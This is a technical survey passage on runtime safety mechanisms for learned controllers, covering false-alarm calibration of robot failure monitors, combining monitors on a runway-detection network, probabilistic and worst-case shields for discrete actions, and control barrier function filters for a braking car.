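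If a robot task lasts 20 seconds, or 200 steps, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step with independent errors would produce at least one false alarm in 87% of successful episodes. Calibrating over episodes keeps this share to no more than 5%, but it requires a higher threshold, which makes small faults harder to detect. Even at 5%, a robot that repeats the task without a break would have about nine interrupted episodes an hour. Each calibration episode also provides only one score, however many frames it contains, so getting 99 scores takes 99 episodes.

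The threshold can change during an episode, because some phases of a task produce high scores even when nothing is wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates such a threshold by extending all recorded episodes to the same length. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) uses constant thresholds because its tasks vary too much in length. After 40 seconds, the robot may be grasping an object in one run and already have finished in another.

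Real false-alarm rates can be well above the target. *SAFE* (2025), which also uses a changing threshold, reports that its rates can deviate from the guarantee because calibration and test scores may not come from the same distribution. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for several robot monitors so that 5% of successful validation episodes raised an alarm. On new episodes, a monitor that checked whether the arm had stopped making progress raised false alarms in about 7%, and a monitor similar to the one in *SAFE* raised them in 26.5% on average.

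When engineers refit a detector after a policy update, they also need fresh data to recalibrate its threshold. Zhou and colleagues warn against raising a threshold merely to reduce interventions, because this can hide a decline in safety. If alarms become more frequent, engineers should first find out why.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, bound false alarms over an episode without a calibration set. They start with a barrier certificate, a function *B* that assigns a number to each state and should not rise on average as long as the safety argument built on it holds. Their monitor keeps a measure of evidence *M*, which starts at 1 and changes with each step:

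M_{t+1} = M_t · (1 + λ_t · (B(x_{t+1}) − B(x_t))).

The monitor must fix the weight λ before the new state arrives and keep it small enough that *M* cannot become negative. If *B* does not rise on average, neither does *M*, and by Ville's inequality the chance that *M* ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For a 5% limit, the alarm level is 20, and the guarantee holds however long the episode lasts. If λ is 5 and *B* starts to rise by 0.02 at every step, *M* grows by 10% per step and passes 20 at the 32nd step, or after 3.2 seconds at 10 steps a second. An alarm is evidence that the certificate no longer fits the machine's behaviour, which may happen well before the machine is in danger, or without any danger.

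### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A simple way to suppress brief false alarms is to respond only when several consecutive scores exceed the threshold. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes the usual method, a counter that goes up by one after each positive test and returns to zero after the first negative one. The operator gets an alert when the counter reaches a set number.

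Requiring three exceedances in a row removes far fewer false alarms when errors persist across steps than when they are independent. Suppose a monitor runs at 10 steps a second and 1% of normal steps exceed the threshold, giving 360 false alarms an hour without the rule. If the errors are independent, three in a row happen about once in a million steps, or once every 28 hours. But successive frames are usually alike. Suppose that, after one false alarm, the next step has an 80% chance of another because the same strange shadow is still there. The 360 false alarms then come in about 72 runs with an average length of five steps. Of these runs, 64% last at least three steps, so the rule still leaves about 46 false alarms an hour.

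The rule also delays true alarms. At 10 steps a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds. A fault that affects only one or two frames will never trigger the alarm. A majority vote over the last few steps is less strict, since a single low score does not reset it. Using two thresholds, a high one to start the alarm and a lower one to end it, keeps the alarm from switching on and off repeatedly when the score hovers around one of them.

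*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) used a three-frame rule for a monitor that reads the internal values of robot policies. In one set of simulated tasks, the monitor detected 99% of the failures, typically 10 steps after they began, and raised a false alarm in 3% of the successful episodes. On a real robot, a single false alarm meant a rate of 13%, because there were too few successful attempts to estimate reliably how often false alarms would interrupt daily use.

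Engineers can include the waiting rule in the conformal calibration. Three consecutive scores all exceed a threshold exactly when the lowest of them does, so the program can calculate the lowest of the last three scores at every step and use the highest of these values in each episode as that episode's calibration score. The 5% bound then applies to the complete rule, even if successive frames are not independent.

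### How many false alarms are affordable

The right target depends on what an alarm triggers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues worked this out for a simulated robot arm that stops and starts over after each alarm. They weighted a reset ten times as heavily as a typical successful attempt.

In one of the two main tests, about 137 of every 1,000 attempts failed, all by running out of time after 220 steps. The lack-of-progress monitor detected 88% of these failures, on average at step 133, so each detection saved 87 steps. Per 1,000 attempts, the detections saved the equivalent of about 11 resets. Each false alarm used the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to abandon an attempt that would have succeeded and then repeat it. About nine false alarms, or 1% of the 863 successful attempts, were therefore enough to cancel the savings, and the monitor's actual false alarm rate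 was 7.25%. Even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would cancel its savings if it raised false alarms in more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts.

Judged only on time and resets, none of the monitors did better than never intervening in these two tests. On the same measure, one monitor did better in some tests with a weakened policy, including one in which 34% of attempts failed, because there were more failures to cut short. If a failure could break the robot or injure someone, an operator could accept many more false alarms, but would have to quantify the harm to work out how many.

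### Combining several monitors

The simplest way to combine monitors is to raise an alarm if any of them does. *VLA-FAIL* combines two detectors this way. The combination detects every fault that at least one monitor detects, but its false-alarm rate can be as high as the sum of the individual rates. To keep the overall rate within 5%, engineers can calibrate each of two monitors to 2.5%. If their false alarms often coincide, these thresholds are stricter than necessary, and calibrating the combined score is better.

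Requiring all monitors to agree before raising an alarm removes false alarms that only one monitor raises, but it also misses every fault that at least one of them cannot detect. This is a poor choice for monitors designed to detect different faults, because a check of the aircraft's position, for example, cannot confirm an alarm about a blurred image.

A monitor can also pool weak evidence from many inputs. With conformal scores, it first converts each score to a p-value, which is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as extreme. Fisher's test, a standard method for combining p-values, assumes that they are independent, but these all depend on the same calibration set. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, if the calibration scores happen to be low, all the new inputs will tend to look unusual. Bates and colleagues calculate that with a large calibration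 set and three times as many new inputs, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%. With 99 calibration scores and 10 inputs a second, a monitor that keeps pooling would reach this ratio of new inputs to calibration scores after 30 seconds.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three monitors together on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They defined the operational design domain (ODD) mainly as a cone in front of the runway. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The ODD also requires clear daylight, distinctive markings and a fully visible runway. The data included no weather information, so the ODD monitor checked only the cone, and the team assumed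 that other sensors would supply the aircraft's position and attitude.

Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 synthetic images from a public collection and kept only the 64% that lay inside the cone. They divided these by runway, with 6,410 images of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. A random division would have put almost identical views of the same runway into both sets and made the network look better than it was.

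The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, including some from outside the cone. An answer counted as correct only if the network marked only the runway and its box overlapped the true one by at least 70% of the area they covered together. By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2% of the images.

The monitors worked in series: first the cone check, then the image-property check for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, and finally a box-abstraction monitor for the model scope. An image had to pass all three, so the combination raised an alarm whenever any monitor did. Three measures, each a share of all *n* images, describe the result:

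- safety gain = (wrong answers that the monitors reject) / n;
- residual hazard = (wrong answers that the monitors accept) / n;
- availability cost = (correct answers that the monitors reject) / n.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's own error rate, which is 0.202 here, apart from rounding. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
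|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 19.5% |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the share of images with undetected errors from 0.202 to 0.105. Dario and colleagues consider the monitors complementary because the combined safety gain is close to the sum of the individual gains (about three quarters of it).

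However, the monitors rejected 41% of all images, including 39% of those the network got right. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have reduced the residual hazard to 0.120, so most of the improvement came from answering less often. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three monitors, hardly better than without any monitor. On these ordinary images, adding the OOD monitor to the other two did not improve the accuracy of the accepted answers.

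This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor. The monitor is right to reject an image from outside the cone even if the network finds the runway, but the availability cost counts that rejection as a loss.

### The same monitors on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with excessive brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage, and they compared only the other two monitors. Some results show that these two behave differently.

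| Damage | Network's error rate | Residual hazard, OOD | Availability cost, OOD | Residual hazard, model scope | Availability cost, model scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 0.242 | 0.153 | 0.311 | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Heavy fog | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.213 | 0.090 |
| Medium frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.326 | 0.108 |
| Light noise | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.280 | 0.114 |
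| Heavy noise | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 0.769 | 0.085 |

The OOD monitor missed almost no errors in heavy fog and none in noise, because it rejected nearly every image. With heavy noise, it rejected all of them, which is reasonable when the network is wrong on four out of five. With light noise, it also rejected nearly all of them, although the network was right on 68%. Medium frosted blur hardly changed the properties the monitor measures, so most errors went undetected.

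The model-scope monitor was the most efficient of the three on ordinary images, but it missed most of the errors on damaged ones. The two monitors therefore complement each other better than the first experiment suggests.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damaged images because such images are rare in practice. Ordinary images mainly determine how often the system is available, and on these the three monitors rejected almost four in ten correct answers. Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is still insufficient for deployment in safety-critical systems, and they describe the loss of availability as a major open problem for all three kinds of monitor.

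## Blocking unsafe choices among discrete actions

When a controller picks from a finite list of actions, such as opening or closing a valve, a program called a shield can check every action before the machine carries one out. The shield uses a model of the surroundings to remove actions that could lead to harm. The monitors in the runway test estimate whether a model's answer is likely to be right, whereas a shield checks what could happen if the machine acted. The ontology in the maze example also blocked moves, but its rules covered only the next cell, while a shield can check many steps ahead.

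### Planning ahead as a game

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a 100-litre hot-water tank that must not overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litres a second whether it is open or closed. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. A learned controller decides every second whether the valve should be open, with the goal of saving heating energy.

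The shield's design is based on a game in which the controller moves the valve and the environment sets the flows to any values within the stated ranges. Each state consists of the water level and the valve's recent positions.

1. Mark every state that breaks a rule as lost.
2. Mark a state as lost if, for each action the controller could take, the surroundings have a reply that leads to a lost state.
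3. Repeat step 2 until no more states change. The states that remain form the winning region.
4. In each of these states, allow only the actions that stay in the winning region whatever the surroundings do.

The resulting shield does not let the controller open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second would add 6 litres and take the level above 99. When the level gets too low, the shield also keeps the valve open until the tank contains 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres. Nobody wrote either threshold into the rules, whereas the cooling project's engineers had to write rules by hand to handle a similar limit on switching chillers.

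### Adding probabilities

A worst-case shield like this one blocks any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. In many situations, that leaves the controller with no allowed actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes shields that tolerate a small risk. The paper models the surroundings as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states and actions and gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the chosen action.

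The risk of an action is the probability of later harm if the controller takes this action now and behaves as safely as possible from then on:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. *V* is 1 in a harmful state and otherwise the lowest risk of any action available there. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold δ.

A hypothetical warehouse robot approaching a crossing can drive on, slow down or stop. The chance that a person steps out close in front of it is 60% if it drives on, 20% if it slows down and zero if it stops. Once a person is close, the probability of a collision is 30% if the robot drives on and 8% if it slows down. Stopping still leaves a 2% risk because the floor is slippery. Since 2% is the lowest achievable risk with a person close, the risk of driving on during the approach is 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%, and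 that of slowing down is 0.2 × 2% = 0.4%.

| State | Action | Risk | Threshold 5% | Threshold 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Drive on | 1.2% | Allowed | Blocked |
| Approaching | Slow down | 0.4% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Approaching | Stop | 0% | Allowed | Allowed |
| Person close | Drive on | 30% | Blocked | Blocked |
| Person close | Slow down | 8% | Blocked | Blocked |
| Person close | Stop | 2% | Allowed | Above the threshold, but least risky |

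With a risk threshold of 1%, no action passes once a person is close. The shields that Pranger and Könighofer (2026) describe in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* then allow only the least risky action, which here is to stop. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows actions whose risk is within a set margin of the lowest. The robot can reach this state even when the shield works correctly, because slowing down leads there only one time in five and so had an acceptable risk of 0.4%.

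A worst-case shield would never let the robot cross. It would allow only stopping as the robot approaches, since both other actions can end in a collision.

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one instead of with a fixed threshold. Their shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the lowest risk in that state. With δ = 0.25 and a person close, slowing down is allowed because a quarter of its 8% risk is 2%, which does not exceed the lowest risk. The rule always allows at least one action, but during the approach the lowest risk is zero, so it allows only stopping. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found the same on their test problems in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Each problem had a way to avoid all risk, so the relative rule allowed no risky action at any setting.

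### Small risks add up

A risk threshold for each decision does not limit the total risk. With a 5% threshold, the shield lets the robot drive on at every crossing, because it calculates the risk of each decision as if the robot would be as careful as possible afterwards. Driving on carries a 1.2% risk of collision each time, so the chance of at least one collision in 60 crossings is 52%. With a 1% threshold, the robot has to slow down, but the chance is still 21%.

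Heck and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated power-management task. An agent trained only for reward reached a bad state with probability 47.9%. A shield that limited the added risk of each step left this figure unchanged, whether the target for total risk was 1%, 5% or 20%. Their own shields, which limit total risk, kept the probability at or just under 5% when that was the target.

They also prove that a shield can't always keep total risk within a limit and leave every safe controller alone. Suppose the limit is 50%, a machine goes left or right with equal probability, and each side has one action that is certain to cause harm. A controller that takes the harmful action only on the left or only on the right meets the limit, but one that takes it on both sides always causes harm. In any one run, the shield has information about only one side, so it can't tell these controllers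 apart and must either interfere with a safe one or let the dangerous one through.

One solution is to give the controller a risk budget and track what remains, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) do in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. At every step, the probability-weighted average of the budgets assigned to the possible next states may not exceed the current budget. If the robot approaches the crossing with 5% and drives on, it could receive 8% if a person is close and 0.5% if the crossing is clear, since 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 0.5% = 5%. With 8%, it may slow down for the person instead of stopping. But if the crossing is clear, it has only 0.5% left for the rest of its route.

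### How far ahead to look

Jansen and colleagues point out that the probability of harm over an unlimited future is often one, and errors in the model also accumulate. Most probabilistic shields therefore look a fixed number of steps ahead. The right number depends on how late the danger can appear.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield with different lookaheads on a simulated crossroads, where an agent commits to one of two roads for 100 steps. The more rewarding road is dangerous. With lookaheads of up to 75 steps, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same share as without a shield, but with 100 steps or more, no episodes were unsafe. In a second task, where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the share of unsafe episodes fell gradually, from 47.1% with a lookahead of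 6 steps to 1.5% with 200. The average reward also fell, from 24.6 to 1.2, because the agent gave up most of the rewarding checkpoints.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield that checked ten steps ahead in the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. With one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the player never won. The ghosts could take more than ten steps to surround the player, so by the time the shield detected the danger, the player could not escape.

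Looking further ahead takes more computing time. Leaving out everything irrelevant to safety, such as which dots the player had eaten, reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹², but the largest shield still took about six hours to compute. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes calculating risks during operation instead, and only for the states the machine may soon reach. However, this calculation has no guaranteed time limit. In the survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) consider the method suitable where the machine can safely wait for the answer. That rules out a car travelling at 20 metres per second, but usually not a warehouse robot.

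### Masking and replacement

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. With masking, the shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. With replacement, the controller chooses freely, and the shield substitutes another action if the choice is unsafe. For example, when a person is close to a robot and the threshold is 5%, masking leaves stopping as the only action the controller can choose. With replacement, the controller may choose to drive on, but the shield sends a stop command instead.

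Masking needs a learning algorithm that accepts such a list, while replacement works with any controller, including a finished one from a supplier. If replacement is used during training, though, the designer must decide what the controller should learn from a correction. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss giving the rejected action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the robot can learn that driving on is a fine choice, because the shield replaces it with stopping. With either option, the finished controller may still propose unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training. A masked controller should also keep its shield, because it has not practiced avoiding the blocked actions by itself.

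Having the shield in place from the start of training helps. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training. Agents trained without a shield could have learned a strategy that conflicts with it, so the shield keeps interrupting them.

The choice of replacement action also affects performance. Many shields use a fixed action or a random safe one, according to Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield simulates what would follow from each safe action, and in small grid worlds even a short simulation could be enough to find the best path. In a simpler method from Alshiekh and colleagues, the controller ranks the actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

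### Building a shield with current tools

Until recently, users had to connect shield software to their training programs by hand. Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit, TempestPy, makes the connection within Python, the language most developers of learned controllers use.

1. The engineer writes a model of the surroundings in PRISM, a language for probabilistic models, and includes only what matters for safety.
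2. The engineer states the property to check, for example the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps.
3. The toolkit calculates the risk of every action in every state once and stores the results.
4. The engineer sets a threshold, such as 0.05. Changing it later needs no new risk calculation.
5. A short translation function, also written by the engineer, converts each observation into a state of the model.
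6. A wrapper around the training environment applies the shield, either as a mask or by replacement.

The same steps work for worst-case shields, with a game as the model. Pranger and Könighofer tried both kinds of shield in small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In one world, slippery tiles could push the agent sideways towards lava. The shielded agent rarely fell in with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, while an unshielded agent kept falling in throughout training. In the other world, an opponent could catch the agent. The worst-case shield, with a threshold of zero, let the agent learn to reach its goal, which the unshielded agent failed to do.

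The toolkit generates the model automatically for these grid worlds, but someone has to write it for any other machine, which Pranger and Könighofer call a formidable challenge. The software also lists every state individually, so it can handle only small models.

### When the model is wrong

The shield guarantees safety only for behaviour that its model includes. If a new pump can deliver 3 litres a second to the water tank, the shield will still let the controller open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank may have received 9 litres and overflowed. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield enters a special state when it observes something the model rules out. The guarantee no longer holds from then on, so engineers should connect that state to an alarm.

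A probabilistic shield can also rely on wrong probabilities. Suppose engineers watched the robot stop for a person 20 times without a collision. The obvious estimate of the risk is zero, but a standard 95% confidence interval reaches up to 17%. After 1,000 stops without a collision, the upper end is below 0.4%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build shields from the worst probabilities within such intervals. In their simulations, shields built from simple estimates often missed the safety target when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields built from intervals met the target, but they restricted the agent more and could not be built with too little data. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to confirm a small risk, so the support for these shields comes mainly from a mathematical proof.

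Even many samples can't prove that an event never happens, so engineers have to either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for every possible one.

Brorholt and colleagues estimate the probabilities while the controller learns, and update the shield at intervals. At first, a cautious shield can't distinguish a dangerous action from an untried one, and if it blocks both, it never gets the data to tell them apart. They therefore let the agent pick a random action, even a blocked one, in 5% of steps. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but on a real machine it would mean deliberately breaking a hard constraint.

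Caution about unfamiliar states can also make a controller less safe. In a simulated task in which an aircraft avoids another plane, the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes with Brorholt and colleagues' standard shield and in 7.3% without one. The agent had found a mediocre route early on. Because this route was familiar, the shield rated it as relatively safe and kept the agent on it, although a better one may have existed.

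Like any safety filter, the shield needs accurate information about the machine's state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) gives the shield a set of states the machine might be in. A careful rule would allow only actions that are safe in all of them. The number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of classes the perception system distinguishes, so the paper suggests calculating the allowed actions only for sets that occur in operation.

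### A shield for a power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests a much simpler shield. The controller operates a simulated transmission grid and can either do nothing or disconnect one line, which changes how the current divides among the others. Before each action, the shield simulates the next step. If any line would carry more than 98% of its permitted load, the shield replaces the action with doing nothing. An episode ends when the grid collapses or after 200 steps.

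| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, 30 episodes | Plain policy | 164.3 | 0.92 | Not given |
| | Policy with shield | 187.6 | 0.89 | Not given |
| | Random actions with shield | 102.1 | 0.96 | Not given |
| Forced line outage, 20 episodes | Plain policy | 50.35 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Policy with shield | 158.0 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
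| | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid not used in training | Plain policy | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Two-level policy | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In normal operation, the shield increased the policy's average by about 23 steps. Choosing actions at random behind the same shield kept the grid running for only 102.1 steps, far fewer than the policy without a shield, because a shield only rejects bad actions and can't supply the good ones a grid needs to keep running.

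After a line outage, the shield tripled the survival time, but the average peak loading was still 1.14, well above the limit of 1 that the shield was supposed to enforce. The likely reason is that the shield replaced unsafe actions with doing nothing, which is safe only if the grid is already safe. After an outage, the remaining lines may overload without any further action. A shield that compared the predicted loading for every action could at least have picked the action with the lowest.

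The two-level policy, which chooses a general goal for the grid and leaves the execution to a lower layer, survived all 200 steps of the outage test. The shield intervened only once every four episodes on average, so the policy itself probably accounts for most of this result. Malik reports no outage result for the policy without the shield, which would have confirmed or ruled this out.

On the large grid, every controller reached the 200-step cap, including the plain policy, so this test provides no evidence that a shield helps a controller survive on an unfamiliar grid. The shield did lower the two-level policy's peak loading from 0.98 to 0.87, but the plain policy peaked at 0.88 without a shield. On another unfamiliar grid, the shielded two-level policy survived 190.2 steps on average, with no other controller for comparison.

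A shield that checks only one step ahead also misses overloads that develop later. Suppose three equal lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, share a load of 180 MW. If the controller disconnects one, the others carry 90 MW each, so the shield allows the action. An hour later the load has risen to 210 MW, and the two remaining lines carry 105 MW each. With all three in service, each would have carried 70 MW. Disconnecting another line would make the overload worse, doing nothing would leave both lines overloaded, and the controller has no action for reconnecting the first line. Malik names delayed overloads as a reason to extend the shield to several steps.

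The study has a single author and took place entirely in simulation. Its description of the shield is also inconsistent. In the main text, the shield searches for the closest safe action, but in the appendix, it replaces the unsafe action with doing nothing. The shield made its predictions with a model from the simulation environment, so they were probably much more accurate than an operator could expect on a real grid. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need a fast approximate model but doesn't test how the shield performs when its predictions are wrong.

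## Correcting continuous commands before they are carried out

A shield removes actions from a list, but throttle, brake and steering commands vary continuously, so they can't be listed. A safety filter can instead correct these commands by varying amounts, for example by changing light throttle to light braking. To determine how much correction is enough, the filter has to account for states beyond the next one.

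### Why obeying every limit now is not enough

In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the limits now, from the safe set, which contains only the states from which a controller can keep obeying them. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which is in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time. The command that made the crash unavoidable came several seconds earlier, and it also broke no limit. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control.

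A filter should therefore keep the machine in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can still avoid harm. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback controller, starting there, keeps the machine within all limits for a fixed time and brings it to a terminal set, where it can remain safe indefinitely. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the fallback is full braking and the terminal set is standing still in front of the obstacle. The recoverable set then contains every combination of distance d and speed v with d ≥ v²/2a, where a is the deceleration under full braking. A fallback that brakes half as hard has a smaller recoverable set. The largest set that any controller could achieve is the viability kernel.

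Most filters have three parts: a monitor that checks where a command would lead, a fallback, and a rule for intervening. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which all three worked. A student pilot in an F-16 fighter lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The monitor detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. The fallback rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The rule was to leave the pilot in control until a collision was imminent.

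The unreliable controller in this case was a person, but the filter would have worked the same way with a neural network in control. Engineers can verify such a filter without analysing the controller it guards, and they don't have to verify it again each time someone retrains that controller. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a filter.

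### A barrier function for a braking car

The F-16's filter switches completely from one controller to another, while a filter based on a control barrier function can make smaller corrections. The barrier function *h* depends on the state and is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter limits how fast *h* may fall.

Take a car that can brake at up to *a* = 8 m/s². A natural choice for *h* is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

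h = d − v²/(2a).

The distance *d* shrinks by *v* metres every second. If the car brakes at *b*, its speed falls by *b* every second, which shortens the stopping distance at a rate of vb/a. The margin therefore changes at the rate

dh/dt = −v + vb/a.

The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is the decay rate. A large margin may shrink quickly, but a small one may hardly shrink at all. If the condition always holds, *h* stays above h(0)·e^(−γt), so a margin that starts out positive never reaches zero. Combining the two lines gives the braking that the filter requires:

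b ≥ a(1 − γh/v).

At 20 metres per second, an emergency stop takes 25 metres. If the obstacle is 30 metres ahead, *h* is 5 metres, and with a decay rate of 1 per second the car must brake at no less than 8 × (1 − 5/20) = 6 m/s². The table repeats the calculation for other distances. Its last column gives the real margin on a road that allows only half the braking, where a stop takes 50 metres.

| Distance | Margin *h* | What the filter requires | Real margin with half the braking |
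|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 30 m | Acceleration of no more than 4 m/s² | 5 m |
| 45 m | 20 m | No acceleration | −5 m |
| 35 m | 10 m | Braking of at least 4 m/s² | −15 m |
| 30 m | 5 m | Braking of at least 6 m/s² | −20 m |
| 25 m | 0 m | Full braking, 8 m/s² | −25 m |

If the policy proposes enough braking, the filter passes the command on unchanged. Otherwise, it raises the braking to the minimum required.

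The decay rate determines how early the filter acts. With γ = 2, the car may hold its speed until it is 35 metres from the obstacle, but then has to brake more sharply. With γ = 0.5, the filter blocks acceleration once the car is within 65 metres, which is comfortable for passengers but a nuisance in dense traffic.

The formula never requires more than full braking while *h* is positive, because *h* already accounts for the brakes' limit. If an engineer chose *h* = *d* instead, d*h*/d*t* would be −*v*, which has no braking term, so the condition could not determine a brake command. Kim and colleagues name the choice of *h* as the main difficulty of the method. A geometric rule, such as a minimum distance, doesn't guarantee that a permitted command exists, and it is hard to find a function that does for complicated machines with limited actuators.

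### What happens when the numbers are wrong

On the slippery road, the filter still uses a deceleration of 8 m/s², so its arithmetic is correct but it wrongly classifies the car as safe at both 45 and 30 metres. At 45 metres, it calculates a margin of 20 metres and lets the car hold its speed, although the car would hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second even if it braked fully at once. At 30 metres, full braking would only reduce the impact speed to about 13 metres per second (46 km/h).

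One remedy is to design the filter for the worst road it may encounter. With *a* = 4 and a decay rate of 1, the filter would forbid acceleration starting at 70 metres instead of 45, even on dry roads. Another remedy is to estimate the available braking while driving, but gentle braking reveals little about it.

Measurement errors can also reduce the margin. Suppose the filter receives a distance of 30 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, but the real values are 27 and 21. It calculates a margin of 5 metres, but the real margin is −0.6 metres. Gao and colleagues therefore include fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among a filter's practical requirements, along with corrections the machine can carry out and a fallback for when the calculation fails.

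The filter should also account for delays. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car travels another four metres first, so the filter should apply the formula to the state it predicts for when the brakes respond. At 26 metres, the margin is 1 metre and the required braking is 7.6 m/s² instead of 6 m/s².

The derivation also assumes that the filter acts continuously, whereas a computer sends commands at intervals. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, prove that the condition carries over to short steps with an error that vanishes as the steps shrink, and they consider steps of 0.01 seconds or less short enough for typical simulations. In the braking example, even a step of 0.05 seconds leaves a margin of 4.752 metres, which is above the 4.75 metres the condition requires.

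Yang and colleagues also give a formula for commands with several dimensions. The filter chooses the command that meets the condition and is closest to the proposed one. With a single condition, it can calculate this command directly, without a search. Suppose a robot is half a metre from a pillar, its velocity is the command, and the decay rate is 1. The policy proposes 1 metre per second towards the pillar and 0.4 sideways. The filter cuts the speed towards the pillar to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot slows its approach while still moving around the pillar.

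### Computing the largest recoverable set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability replaces the engineer's guess at *h* with a calculation. It plays the same kind of game as the worst-case shield for the water tank, but over continuous states. In a version with time steps, *g*(x) is the margin to the nearest limit in state *x*, and the program repeats

V(x) = min( g(x), max_u min_w V(f(x, u, w)) )

until *V* stops changing. *V* is then the smallest margin the machine will ever have if the controller chooses the best commands *u* and the surroundings the worst disturbances *w*. States where *V* isn't negative form the viability kernel. A filter can leave the policy alone inside this set and call on the fallback only at the edge, so it interferes as little as any safe filter can.

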